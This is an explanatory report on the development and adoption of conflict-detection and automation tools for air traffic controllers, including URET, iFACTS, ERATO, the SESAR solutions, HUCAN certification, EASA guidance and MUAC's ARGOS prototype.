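No source gives a single reason for the delay, but the sources do record several obstacles. The rules needed extensive validation. Bresolle, Benhacene and colleagues (2000), in *Advanced decision aids for Air Traffic Controllers*, found controllers using ERATO in ways its designers had not expected, and hoped to use this finding to improve it. ERATO was also introduced as part of a fully electronic workstation, which Brest was the first French centre to have, so it probably had to wait for the rest of the equipment. That equipment was part of a troubled modernisation effort. Capo-Canellas (2023), reporting to the French Senate's finance committee, described repeated and costly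 changes of plan, and had judged in 2018 that French air traffic control was twenty years behind its counterparts elsewhere. Organisational problems therefore seem to have contributed to the delay as much as the algorithm did.

The operational version gives controllers more help than the designers planned in 1994. One tool calculates how close two aircraft will come and when, and uses three colours to show whether the controller should act, watch or do nothing. Controllers no longer have to estimate this distance. That probably prevents mistakes, but it also removes some of the practice that Gaillard and Leroux wanted to preserve.

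DGAC reports that traffic at Brest grew by 14% between 2015 and 2017, yet losses of separation fell and delay fell by 10%. When a sector is too busy, managers cap the number of aircraft entering it each hour. These caps rose by between 2% and 27% in all ten of the sectors and combinations of sectors that DGAC lists.

This before-and-after record is the most detailed of the three, but it cannot isolate the tool's effect. DGAC also credits staffing and new ways of managing traffic flow. Managers set the caps, so an increase partly reflects their confidence. The comparison leaves out 2016, when delays peaked after serious technical failures during the changeover. The 2015 starting point was also unusually low if training took controllers away from their sectors that year. Bordeaux, which changed later and coordinated more closely with airlines and neighbouring centres, recovered faster.

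Delays remained a national problem despite the gains at Brest. A French Senate report published in June 2026 found that delays caused by the French service rose by 60% between 2019 and 2025, to 6.6 million minutes.

### When the tool itself fails

Controllers using any of the three tools must cope if it stops working or misleads them. Shorrock and Straeter (2004) drew on earlier research and interviews with thirty staff at European control centres for the EUROCONTROL report *Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (its abstract gives three centres and its summary four). They shared the National Research Council's concerns about monitoring and recovery time, and warned that a backup computer may not help because one fault can disable both it and the main computer.

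The researchers used the interviews to relate the research to working experience, and built a method for predicting how staff would recover from a given failure. The method traces a failure from its cause and setting through its effects and the recovery to the outcome. They still wanted to test its predictions against recoveries in simulators or live operations. The interviews therefore provide no recovery times for the time-critical recoveries that the council had described.

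Shorrock and Straeter also warned that parts which each work as intended can be dangerous together. Galouzeau de Villepin (2001) took the same view in *A Safety-Centered Approach to Developing New Air Traffic Management Tools* when specifying EUROCONTROL's own medium-term conflict detection tool, then still in development. The safety analysis covered the controllers as well as the software. With URET, for example, a controller could pick the wrong flight even if the list was accurate and the sorting worked as designed.

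If a centre's conflict probe fails, its controllers still have radar, Conflict Alert and their own judgement. A failure of the electronic list is more serious because the centre loses its main record of its flights, perhaps when only one controller is on duty.

### Why these tools got through

| | URET | iFACTS | ERATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AERA, from the late 1970s; a separate tool from 1995 | NATS's own; planned for service in 2008–9 | Under way by 1991 |
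| First operational use | Prototype 1996; production version December 2001 | November 2011 | December 2015 |
| Function | Detects conflicts, tests route changes, lists flights | Detects conflicts, warns of departures from plan | Selects relevant aircraft, calculates separation, tests solutions |
| Who decides | Controller | Controller | Controller |
| Reported effects | 60,000 fewer miles a day at ten centres; no clear trend in errors | Delay of 7.3 seconds per flight in the year of introduction; no separate estimate for the tool | At Brest, 10% less delay and fewer losses of separation in 2017 than in 2015 |

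One explanation for these tools' success is that a controller can ignore a wrong answer. URET supports this, since controllers examined at most about 2% of its warnings in Corker's observations and the FAA could still extend it from centre to centre. A system that sent its own clearances could not have stayed in service with so many false alarms.

But this explanation covers only one kind of mistake. A controller can dismiss a false warning, but may never notice that a warning is missing or that a filter has left out an aircraft. It also doesn't distinguish these tools from advisory ones, since a controller can reject a suggested manoeuvre too. The closest comparison is PARR, MITRE's addition to URET. It is known to have reached only laboratory evaluations, so being easy to ignore was evidently not enough for a tool to enter service. PARR also had a practical handicap, because solutions to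 predicted conflicts are of little use to controllers who don't read the predictions.

Cheaper integration helps to explain why URET entered service, since it took its data from the existing main computer instead of replacing it. The prototype had its own screen and keyboard, which later made it awkward for a controller working alone. Cheaper integration does not explain why iFACTS and ERATO entered service, because iFACTS needed a huge training programme and ERATO came with a completely new workstation.

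In each case the sponsor also ran the control centres, which gave it power over adoption. The FAA ordered controllers to use URET's list as their main source of flight data, and three of the four centres that received it in 2003 and 2004 were using it in every sector within five months. By then the training was better and the system had fewer faults. Yet sponsorship did not guarantee quick adoption, since the FAA also sponsored AERA, and ERATO took 24 years to enter service despite its French sponsorship.

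Early involvement of controllers has better support, provided they could use the tool on real traffic. AERA also had teams of controllers, but they were judging a future system. Controllers at Indianapolis worked with a prototype, found that it added to their work, and got the flight list they came to value most. Use at Indianapolis and Memphis became universal only in July 1999, when an upgrade let controllers send route changes directly from URET. Controllers adopted URET when it saved them work, and how well it predicted conflicts had little to do with their decision.

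Three successes are not enough to show how much each of these causes contributed, because the cancelled tools have no operating records for comparison. AERA's later packages might have proved unusable in service, or controllers might have changed them as they changed URET.

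## SESAR project records and the path from research to a controller's tool

URET, iFACTS and ERATO each came from one country's effort to re-equip its control centres. Much of the later European work went through SESAR, in which air traffic control providers, manufacturers and laboratories from many countries share the research. SESAR's documents show in unusual detail how far each tool's development got, but the participants wrote most of those documents.

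### Who pays, and for which stage

SESAR is the technical side of the Single European Sky, a policy the EU launched in 2004. Each country's provider controlled its own airspace with its own procedures and custom-built tools. Airlines and other users paid up to €9 billion a year for this, or about €900 per flight, according to the European Court of Auditors' report *Single European Sky* (2017).

The EU committed €3.8 billion to SESAR for 2005 to 2020, including €2.5 billion for deployment, according to the European Court of Auditors' 2019 press release *EU regulation fosters air traffic management modernisation, but EU funding largely unnecessary*. EUROCONTROL and the industrial partners also contribute. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a public-private partnership, manages the research. The SESAR Deployment Manager, run by an alliance of airlines, airports and air traffic control providers, coordinates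 putting the results into use.

SESAR research begins with exploratory projects, such as AGENT, which test whether an idea is worth pursuing. In industrial research, manufacturers and providers then develop promising ideas until a company can decide whether to build a product. Deployment follows if providers want the product. SESAR has measured progress on a European scale of eight maturity stages. The table applies this scale to an imaginary conflict tool.

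| Stage | Name | Question for a conflict tool |
|---|---|---|
| V0 | Needs | What problem do controllers have? |
| V1 | Scope | What should the tool do, and where? |
| V2 | Feasibility | Does a prototype work, and can controllers accept it? |
| V3 | Pre-industrial development | Does it fit with the other tools and bring enough benefit to justify a product? |
| V4 | Industrialisation | Can a manufacturer build it to the required standard? |
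| V5 | Deployment | Can a centre install it and train its staff? |
| V6 | Operations | Does it work in daily service? |
| V7 | Decommissioning | How does the centre replace it? |

The joint undertaking's work covers V1 to V3. When a SESAR document describes a tool as validated at V3, a manufacturer has enough evidence to decide whether to proceed with it, but controllers may never have used it to control real traffic. Newer projects instead use technology readiness levels, a general engineering scale from 1 to 9.

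### Solution 27 and its four tools

SESAR publishes its results as numbered "solutions". Solution 27 covers aids for en route controllers, and the main project behind it began in April 2010. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2016), which the French provider DSNA wrote, describes ten trials with three providers and two manufacturers.

| Tool | User | What it does | Stage reached by 2016 |
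|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical Controller Tool | Radar controller | Looks 6 to 7 minutes ahead, taking account of the latest headings and levels, and shows which alternatives are clear | V3 |
| Monitoring aid | Both controllers | Warns when an aircraft departs from its predicted path or clearance | V3 |
| Medium-term conflict detection | Planner | Shows the most probable conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead | V2 |
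| TRACT | No direct user | Sends aircraft times to meet at points on their routes, so that fewer conflicts arise | V2 |

The planner's tool had the same problem that had led controllers to ignore URET's warnings. A program that looks 20 minutes ahead can't report nearly every possible conflict without also raising many false alarms. The team tried showing only the conflicts most likely to persist. Controllers wanted such a tool, especially in free route airspace, where airlines choose their own paths and conflicts no longer recur at familiar crossings. But they found neither version in the trials good enough to use.

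The eATM Portal, the online version of SESAR's master plan, lists Solution 27 as "MTCD and conformance monitoring tools", even though the project did not finish the first of these, the medium-term conflict detection (MTCD) tool.

TRACT was the most ambitious of the four because it resolved conflicts automatically. It used small speed changes, which work only if they begin early. In the earlier crossing example, aircraft B would have to slow by about 30 knots to arrive 23 seconds later. With 20 minutes left, slowing from 480 knots to 471 would be enough, and neither the pilot nor the controller would have much to do.

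However, a change of 9 knots is only about 2% of the aircraft's speed, so an ordinary error in the predicted speed could cancel it. The method therefore needs aircraft that can reach a point at a set time, and this requirement was one of Granger and colleagues' objections to ARC 2000.

In 2016 the SESAR Joint Undertaking reported that TRACT had reached "technical feasibility and operational acceptability", and recommended further work on its algorithm and display. *SESAR Solution PJ.10-02a SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (2019), the Joint Undertaking's requirements document for the next project, states that TRACT had not been validated with controllers, although it had inspired services for earlier stages of planning. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither explains why the next project left TRACT out. The tools that went forward left the choice of manoeuvre to a controller.

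### PJ.10-02a and a gain of 4%

From 2017 to 2019, PJ.10-02a tried to finish the planner's tool and extend the tactical one to the busy airspace around airports. Its first phase consisted of one fast-time and four human-in-the-loop simulations. The second had seven exercises, in settings including Stockholm's approach airspace, free routes over Switzerland and the en route sectors of the Prague centre.

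The project improved two ways of testing a solution. A "what-if" probe tests one change at a time, as URET did, while a "what-else" probe tests several at once. With the second, a controller who selects a climbing aircraft might see that 33,000 and 35,000 feet are clear but 34,000 is not. This is close to resolution advice, but the program does not recommend a level.

A third tool let the planner send an aircraft through a new point and back to its route. SESAR calls this a closed clearance, because the program receives the whole new path. An ordinary heading is open, because the program has no information about when the aircraft will turn back. Open headings had caused many of URET's false alarms. In the Prague exercise, planners used closed clearances and datalink to resolve likely conflicts before the aircraft reached the radar controller.

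In 2019 the partners split the project in two. PJ.10-02a1 contained the tools ready for V3. PJ.10-02a2, still at V2, covered tools that use the future path that the aircraft computes on board and sends to the ground. The split allowed the mature tools to go forward, but it also took the less mature ones out of the test the project had to pass.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Contextual note* (2019) concludes that PJ.10-02a1 brings important benefits at a reasonable cost. The evidence for this is uneven.

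| Area | Reported result | Basis or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, planner's tool | About 4% more | An average that combines results with expert judgement |
| Capacity, tactical tool | 5.93% more | Extends Solution 27's figures to airspace around airports |
| Controllers' workload | 1.6 to 5.6% less en route, 0.7% less around airports | No firm figure for the cost saving in free route airspace |
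| Safety | Fewer conflicts where analysis was possible | Most exercises were inconclusive |
| Fuel | No significant harm | Exercises disagreed about savings |

A gain of 4% would let a sector that handles 50 flights an hour take 52. That may well be worth the money, but it is small compared with the target of tripling European airspace capacity, which a SESAR Joint Undertaking page about Solution 27 mentions. Tripling capacity would take 28 successive gains of 4%. The figure of 5.93% is also less precise than it looks, because the project carried it over from one kind of airspace to another.

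The safety result is the weakest because the exercises produced too few conflicts to compare the new tools with the old. Experts instead examined the safety-related events that did occur. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reported that the planner's rerouting tool "indicated possible safety benefits", including greater separation margins. In a public summary, *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks*, it wrote that the results "showed" greater separation margins. A provider that read only the summary would overestimate the strength of the evidence.

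The full benefit of more accurate predictions also depends on controllers trusting them enough to leave smaller margins. Fast-time simulation showed a clear reduction in the controller's work, but it assumed this trust, which PJ.10-02a's partners expected to come only with experience. The partners also advised each provider to adjust the tools to its own airspace and do its own cost-benefit analysis before buying them.

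### What providers adopted, and what came next

Free routes gave providers a reason to install the tools. The eATM Portal states that free route airspace needs conflict detection, support for resolving conflicts, and monitoring, and that each provider may choose the medium-term tool, the tactical tool or both. Italy's provider, ENAV, has completed an automatic tactical controller tool for en route traffic with EU support, according to the SESAR Deployment Manager's *ENAV completes SESAR deployment Implementation Project Automatic Tactical Controller Tool implementation*. The tool warns controllers of potential conflicts within a period the provider can set.

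This is the part of Solution 27 that had reached V3, which is good evidence that research can reach service. It is a modest tool, closer to URET than to Erzberger's resolver.

Research on better predictions continued in Solution 53B. Its full title, in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 53B*, refers to conflict tools "enabled by reduced trajectory prediction uncertainty". The solution aimed to reduce both the controller's work per aircraft and the extra margins left for error. A further project, ATC-TBO, continues this research. TBO stands for trajectory-based operations, in which the ground and the aircraft work from the same predicted path.

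HAVEN, a three-year project coordinated by the manufacturer Thales, goes further. According to sUAS News' *SESAR* (2026), the partners plan AI modules to detect and resolve conflicts, avoid bad weather and issue clearances. They also plan a "digital ATCO" (air traffic controller) that would do routine tasks by itself while people kept control of critical decisions. The partners include DSNA and providers from Portugal, Sweden, Hungary, Austria, Ireland and Croatia.

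These were still aims in July 2026. HAVEN's target is readiness level 6, a demonstration in a relevant environment, as part of a platform for use from 2030 onwards. Much depends on which tasks the partners count as routine, because a controller may give dozens of climb clearances a day, any of which can create a conflict.

### How to approve a program that nobody wrote line by line

A system like HAVEN's needs approval before it can handle real traffic. HUCAN, a SESAR project on the certification of highly automated systems, studied why such approval is difficult to get. It ran from September 2023 to February 2026, and the EU paid its whole cost of €998,900, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking.

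In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues explain that certification has traditionally checked whether developers followed detailed requirements. This suits a program whose behaviour follows from written rules. With AIRPAC, an inspector could have read the rule that rejected a turn at a small crossing angle and checked the angle in it. A neural network trained on controllers' solutions, like the one in MAHALO, has no such rule. Its choice depends on a great many numbers set during training, so the inspector has to judge it by its training data and its behaviour in tests.

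The problem gets worse if developers bring a system to readiness level 6 before they talk to the regulator, because they may then find that they lack essential evidence or have to redesign the system. HUCAN therefore proposed an assessment cycle that starts with the early designs. The team describes the whole system, including the people, and lists what could vary or go wrong. It then builds critical scenarios, judges them for safety and other qualities such as security and legal responsibility, and changes the design before the next round.

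One scenario for a digital controller might be a pilot who refuses a clearance while the human controller is busy with a storm. An early assessment might show that the human controller needs an earlier warning, or that nobody has decided who is responsible if the program gives a second bad instruction. Either fault would be easier to correct on paper than in a finished product.

HUCAN also compared SESAR's research methods with the regulator's guidance. The largest gap was in learning assurance, the evidence that a program has learned properly from suitable data. SESAR's framework had no direct equivalent, and HUCAN's own assessment methods did not include one either, because the team relied on work published elsewhere. Lanzi and colleagues also warn against applying requirements for supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, to reinforcement learning, which may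 produce unexpected behaviour and needs its own assurance methods.

An expert group that included the regulator thought the cycle was sound and useful. Developers found it difficult to apply and asked for practical instructions. HUCAN did not take a system through certification, so these are only opinions about the method. The cycle may well reduce the number of problems found late, but nobody has yet shown that it shortens the path to approval.

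### The European rules in late 2026

The regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), set out what it expected from developers in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) and is now turning this guidance into regulatory material. EASA's levels differ from those of the SESAR scale. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 the person and the system work together.

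In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal on AI in aviation. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning (in which a program looks for patterns in data without labels), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to each branch of aviation. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency was still moving towards those requirements.

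A developer of a learned conflict tool therefore knows broadly what evidence to collect. In a 2026 paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system does its intended job safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions it was designed for. The evidence includes robustness tests, monitoring of performance in use, and data quality controls. For an en route tool, the domain might cover certain sectors, traffic levels and weather, and the developer would also have to show what happens when traffic goes outside it.

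This is enough guidance for a tool that suggests a heading to a controller. It is less helpful for a learned program that issues clearances by itself, because the first proposal stops at Level 2 and how to assure reinforcement learning is still a research problem. The lack of finished rules is an obstacle for the successors of AERA and AGENT, but it can't explain why those two stopped, since neither reached the point of seeking approval as a learned system.

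### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors examined SESAR from outside, and its 2017 report shows how the programme's targets changed.

| Edition of the master plan | Target year | Capacity or delay | Cost per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2020 | 73% more capacity | 50% less |
| 2012 | 2030 | 27% more capacity | 6% less |
| 2015 | 2035 | 10–30% less en route delay | 30–40% less |

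The rows are not directly comparable because the editions used different base years and the 2012 goals covered only the first part of the plan. Traffic had also grown more slowly than planners expected in 2005, which made the original capacity goal less relevant. Even so, two revisions moved the date back by 15 years.

At the end of 2016, only 19% of the planned operational improvements had reached V3, and 61% were still in concept definition. Most of the €700 million that the EU had first set aside for development was already spent. The EU extended the joint undertaking to 2024 and added €585 million.

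The auditors also examined eleven research projects in detail. Five had not delivered everything first promised, and seven were between two and 34 months late. Four had results partly in operational use, and five needed more research before they could bring benefits. One was cancelled because it had not produced the expected benefits, and another supplied work for the master plan. None of the eleven had begun with its own cost-benefit analysis, and nobody had systematically measured the benefits of the results that entered service.

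Part of the problem was that the joint undertaking reported progress as a percentage of each project's latest scope. If a project promised ten results, cut the list to six and delivered all six, its report would show 100%, although it had delivered 60% of the original plan.

The European Commission replied that nobody can know in advance whether research will succeed, so changing a project's scope is a natural way to make the best use of the money. It added that actual gains can be measured only after deployment across Europe, and it denied that the changes had weakened accountability. The first argument is sound, since continuing to fund TRACT only because it was in the original plan would waste money. But it does not justify the way the changes were reported, because the joint undertaking could have published progress against both the old and new plans. The Commission accepted the auditors'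 recommendation to set clear milestones and report regularly on them.

In 2019 the auditors examined deployment and found that EU regulation had helped to coordinate modernisation, but that much of the funding was unnecessary. George Pufan, who led the work, said the benefits of the money spent on deployment were "far from clear". Science|Business' *EU funding air traffic management projects was largely unnecessary* reports that members of the alliance behind the Deployment Manager had also helped to screen their own applications for funding and those of competitors. According to ATC Network's *New report acknowledges value of coordinating ATM modernization through SESAR deployment*, the alliance replied that it had been a pioneer in putting research into practice and that the rules had always allowed for corrections, which doesn't answer the complaint about screening.

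The audits are the best check on the participants' own reports, but they cover management and spending more than the tools. Whether a project finished on time does not determine whether its tools work well or whether controllers want them. Evidence about the tools still comes mainly from partners who helped set the targets and had an interest in meeting them. These partners also reported failures, such as the unusable planner's tool and the inconclusive safety results, which makes their favourable findings more believable.

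Responsibility for a tool also becomes unclear when its project ends. The joint undertaking owns the results of PJ.10-02a, but the undertaking's work stops at V3. After that, a manufacturer has to see a market for the tool, and a provider has to pay for installation, training and a safety case. ENAV paid for these for the tactical tool. No provider committed to developing TRACT further, and its ideas passed to other planning services. HUCAN ended in February 2026, before its method had been used on real projects. SESAR is revising its own validation methods and could adopt parts of HUCAN's.

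## ARGOS, a prototype built inside an operating control centre

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre (MUAC) is developing a system called ARGOS (ATC Real Ground-breaking Operational System) for its own controllers, so it can avoid some of the steps between a SESAR research project and a working tool. Carvell and colleagues consider ARGOS the closest any system has come to automating controllers' decisions.

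MUAC is a demanding place to attempt this. It controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. According to EUROCONTROL (2026), it handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025, or about 5,000 a day. Climbing and descending traffic is harder to predict, and EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019), a set of slides from the centre, puts its share of MUAC's traffic at 80%.

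### From the night shift to a strategy

The original idea was a system that could control air traffic between 01:00 and 03:00. The goal was to fully automate basic traffic in a perfect environment, and a quiet night is closer to that than a summer afternoon. People are also poorly suited to night work, and MUAC wanted to take controllers out of situations where they have so little to do that their performance suffers.

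The centre later experienced this problem during the pandemic. Hendrickx, the head of air traffic management development at MUAC, noted that controllers found it boring to work with so few aircraft and went through intensive training to stay competent.

A 2017 study of automation at MUAC expanded the idea into a strategy. It found that the centre had been developing individual products without a systematic plan or a dedicated focus on automation. Difficulties increased as automation progressed. Many people at the centre believed that automating human tasks one by one would eventually lead to full automation, but the study raised the possibility that this was a myth.

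MUAC then aimed to fully automate the planning done before aircraft reach a sector, help controllers make and carry out decisions in complex traffic, and let a program keep basic traffic apart by itself. ARGOS serves the last two aims.

### Paths A and B

MUAC's strategy distinguishes three stages of automation.

| Stage | Who makes the decisions | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred | Controllers, with the help of automated tools | Controllers |
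| Technology-centred | Mostly the automation | Controllers |
| Full automation | The automation | The system itself and a few engineers |

Path A automates more and more functions for all traffic, as AERA's packages would have done. According to MUAC, it inevitably leads through the technology-centred stage, in which controllers watch a machine that makes most of the decisions.

MUAC chose Path B, which fully automates a small, simple part of the traffic and then expands to more of it. In a sector with twenty aircraft, the program might begin with four, all crossing at a constant level, while the controller handles the other sixteen as usual. As the program improves, it would take over more of the sixteen.

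*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025), a Delft University of Technology thesis, gives the fullest argument for Path B. When a controller has to check each solution a program proposes, the two work in series. Judging a solution may take the controller as long as finding one, in which case the program saves little work. Giving each full control of different flights lets them work in parallel and avoids this duplication.

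De Rooij also draws on experience with other vehicles. Driverless trains have run for decades on tracks that nobody else uses. Some car companies gradually added functions to ordinary cars, while others, such as Waymo, went straight to driverless taxis that operate only in certain areas. Limiting the conditions made a high level of automation possible sooner for both the trains and the taxis.

The comparison with a train is weaker for Path B in daytime traffic. A train on its own track doesn't meet vehicles with human drivers, but an automated flight would share its sector with flights that a human controller directs. The original night-time idea was closer to the train, because the program could handle every aircraft in the sector.

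MUAC's claim that Path A makes the technology-centred stage inevitable is also too strong. URET, iFACTS and ERATO have helped controllers for years without taking over their decisions. A centre can stop at the human-centred stage, and has to go further only if it wants more capacity than such tools can provide.

### The boundary between basic and complex traffic

Path B depends on distinguishing simple flights from complex ones. MUAC calls a flight "basic" if it needs little attention, such as a high overflight that encounters no other aircraft. Flights that have to change level several times, or that may interact with several others, are "non-basic" or complex.

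The same flight can move from one group to the other. An overflight at 35,000 feet is basic until a storm closes its route or another aircraft has to climb through its level. The program must then either hand the flight back to the controller just as it becomes difficult, or keep it and deal with traffic the program was not meant to handle.

Handing over very simple flights also saves controllers little work. De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, point out that researchers in the 1990s proposed setting aside problem-free flights, but that controllers already paid these flights little attention. They conclude that the program should also take flights that need active control. To gain much from Path B, MUAC therefore has to include harder flights, where sorting mistakes are most likely to matter.

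A shared sector also creates "mixed" pairs, in which a controller directs one aircraft and the program the other. With twenty aircraft, as in the earlier calculation, an even split produces 100 mixed pairs, while giving the program two aircraft or eighteen produces only 36. Most of these pairs will never conflict, but because there are more of them near an even split, Path B may also have an awkward middle stage.

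De Rooij and colleagues describe several ways to resolve a mixed conflict. The controller can solve it alone or hand the second aircraft to the program, which then controls both. The program can propose a solution and wait for approval, or carry it out unless the controller objects. It can also steer its own aircraft around the controller's, though manoeuvring only one aircraft may produce a poorer solution. Every option except the last brings back some of the work in series that Path B was meant to avoid.

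### The rules

ARGOS relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually lead to a good solution. One rule, that the solution must be free of conflicts, is absolute. Others describe what the program should try to do for each flight.

- Send it directly to the point where it leaves the sector.
- Climb it to its transfer level, the level agreed with the next sector, as soon as possible.
- If the transfer level is lower, descend it as late as possible.
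- Put aircraft that leave through the same point in a suitable order.
- Keep it inside the airspace for which the centre is responsible.

Suppose an aircraft enters at 30,000 feet and has to leave at 36,000. With no other traffic, ARGOS would send it straight to the exit and start its climb immediately, which shortens the flight and usually saves fuel. If another aircraft is crossing at 33,000 feet, the program could stop the climb at 32,000 feet until the two have passed, or turn one of them and let the climb continue.

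The list of rules doesn't determine which of these is better. By 2023, Hendrickx's more advanced requirements included scoring solutions for safety and efficiency, much as Spencer's plan critics had done in 1989. They also included solutions involving several interacting aircraft, avoidance of active military areas, and digital versions of the agreements with neighbouring centres. A new basic requirement was that solutions be stable. A program that switches between a left and a right turn each time the radar updates would be useless to a controller, even if both turns were safe.

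The rules depend on accurate predictions, especially of climbs. In a keynote presentation, Santurbano described ARGOS as using equations of motion, possibly with speed profiles learned from data. Hendrickx likewise planned to use learned models of speed and vertical rate that account for aircraft type, operator and temperature. With such models, ARGOS would be a rules-based controller that uses learned predictions.

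### A margin that grows with time

ARGOS requires more distance between aircraft the further ahead it looks. MUAC increased these distances between 2019 and 2023. The last two rows of the table apply them to airliners A and B from the earlier example, whose tracks cross at right angles.

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Required distance now | 5 miles | 5 miles |
| One minute ahead | 5.5 miles | 6 miles |
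| Eight minutes ahead | 6.5 miles | 8 miles |
| At 5.25 minutes, by interpolation | 6.1 miles | 7.2 miles |
| Delay to B | 35 seconds | 47 seconds |

MUAC gives only the distances at zero, one and eight minutes. The interpolation assumes that the requirement rises in a straight line between one minute and eight. For a time of t minutes, the required distance s is then

s = 5.5 + (t − 1) ÷ 7 in 2019

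s = 6 + 2(t − 1) ÷ 7 in 2023

A and B are closest after 5.25 minutes. By the earlier formula, B has to lose s√2 − 4 miles to pass A at a distance of s miles. To pass at exactly 5 miles, B needs a delay of only 23 seconds.

The extra distance allows for prediction errors. Suppose two aircraft on similar crossing tracks are eight minutes from their closest approach, and one flies slower than predicted while the other flies faster by the same percentage. The 2019 margin keeps them 5 miles apart if each error is no more than about 1.7%. The 2023 margin allows for errors of up to about 3.3%. MUAC gives no reason for the change, but doubling the tolerance would be a sensible response if the predictions proved less accurate than expected.

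A margin that shrinks as the aircraft approach each other also helps keep solutions stable. If B's predicted distance from A falls from 7.2 miles to 6.5 over the next three minutes, the required distance will also have fallen, to about 6.4 miles, so ARGOS can keep its plan. If the required distance were fixed at 7.2 miles, ARGOS would have to issue another instruction.

However, a longer delay also brings B closer to C, the third aircraft in the earlier example. A wider horizontal margin helps little if an aircraft climbs more slowly than predicted and is still at the wrong level when the tracks cross.

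### Questions a controller can ask

A controller who sees an aircraft fly past its turning point or stay low needs to find out whether the program has a reason. MUAC therefore drew up eight questions that the second version of the prototype had to answer.

The controller can ask about exceptions to the usual rules: why an aircraft is on a heading instead of flying direct, why it has not yet begun to climb or descend, or why it has already begun. The controller can also ask what the program assumed when it chose the solution, such as the rate of climb. Other questions cover whether two selected aircraft are free of conflict, when a flight will transfer to the next sector, in what order aircraft will reach the exit, and what plan is possible for a flight that has not yet arrived.

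The heuristics make the first three questions fairly easy to answer. An aircraft normally flies direct, so if it doesn't, another aircraft or a restriction must be in the way, and the program can name it. AIRPAC gave a similar explanation in the 1980s by showing the rule that had rejected a turn. With both programs, a controller can check the reason against the traffic.

These answers help a controller who has noticed something odd. In basic traffic, MUAC expects the controller to be "barely in the loop" and unaware of many of the program's actions. It argues that controllers already don't follow every aircraft all the time, and claims that ARGOS will bring them back into the situation when necessary. The first point is reasonable, since controllers dismiss many flights at a glance, but they have at least seen those flights and decided that they need no attention. MUAC's slides report no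 experimental result to show whether ARGOS can bring a controller back in time, a question RAND also asked about AERA.

MUAC's plan for 2030 also makes the controller's role less clear. *MUAC CONOPS 2030*, by Parys and Hendrickx, describes automated systems that can control non-complex flights with datalink by themselves, but under the "full control and supervision" of controllers. In 2019, MUAC had promised not to force controllers into a monitoring role. If controllers have to supervise every flight that ARGOS handles, they will be doing much of the work that Path B was supposed to spare them.

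### Checking that the aircraft will obey

In voice control, the pilot reads each instruction back and the controller listens for mistakes. A program that sends clearances by datalink needs another way to check whether the crew has understood. Hendrickx's scheme compares each clearance with data that the aircraft transmits.

| Clearance | Data used for the check |
|---|---|
| New level | The altitude the crew has selected on board |
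| New route | The path that the onboard computer intends to fly |
| New radar code | The code the aircraft transmits |
| New radio frequency | A report in a later version of the datalink standard |

Suppose ARGOS clears an aircraft to climb from 30,000 feet to 34,000, and the pilot selects 35,000 by mistake. At 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft takes 2 minutes and 40 seconds to reach 34,000 feet. If the pilot selects the altitude promptly, the ground system can use that selection to detect the error well before then. Without the selected altitude, radar would reveal the mistake only after the aircraft had passed 34,000 feet.

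The check on routes needs equipment that few aircraft have used so far. De Rooij reports that in 2024 about 130 of MUAC's 5,500 daily flights, or 2.4%, set up the necessary connection. The centre expected about 800 in 2026, or around 15%. From 2028 the equipment will be compulsory on newly built European aircraft, so older aircraft without it will keep flying for years.

Datalink itself is much more common. Since 2020, European rules have required it on nearly all flights above 28,500 feet. But messages take longer to arrive than spoken instructions, and international guidance advises against using datalink when an instruction is urgent. This favours a program that plans several minutes ahead, and means the controller would probably have to step in by radio if a conflict appeared at short notice.

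None of these checks shows whether the clearance was right. If ARGOS wrongly sends an aircraft to an occupied level and the pilot selects that level correctly, the data will still match. Detecting such an error requires a separate check on the traffic, such as the centre's existing conflict alerts.

### Sharing a sector in the Delft simulator

Researchers at Delft worked with MUAC to test whether controllers would accept sharing a sector with a program. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024), six MUAC controllers handled 95 minutes of simulated traffic above the Netherlands and part of Germany. The traffic consisted of 104 flights, with an average of 21 in the airspace at once. The controllers could hand any flight to the program and take it back whenever they liked.

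The program was much simpler than ARGOS. It kept its own aircraft apart by changing their levels, but could not turn them or send them on direct routes. Controllers had to resolve all mixed conflicts. The simulation had no wind, and simulated pilots obeyed every instruction immediately by datalink.

Each controller saw a different suggestion for dividing the flights with the program. One suggestion was that the program take the flights that had to climb or descend by more than 2,000 feet. Another was that it take half of the airspace and leave the other half to the controller. Most controllers largely ignored the suggestions. All of them gave the program at least half of the flights present, and some at times gave it every flight. Across the six runs, the controllers handled flights themselves for only 23% of the total flight time.

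After a short training session, the same controllers had reported very little trust in the program, but they came to consider the arrangement acceptable as they gained experience with it. One said it was comfortable to watch a fully automated sector, but after about an hour began redirecting flights by hand to test the program. De Rooij and colleagues thought boredom might have been the reason. If so, even this short run reproduced one of the problems that Path B was meant to prevent.

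The controllers' willingness to delegate is weaker evidence for automation than it appears from the figures. *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation en-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that controllers usually gave a flight a direct, conflict-free path before handing it over. They kept flights that needed level changes or unusual routes. So in many cases the controller had already solved the problem, and the program only had to continue with the solution.

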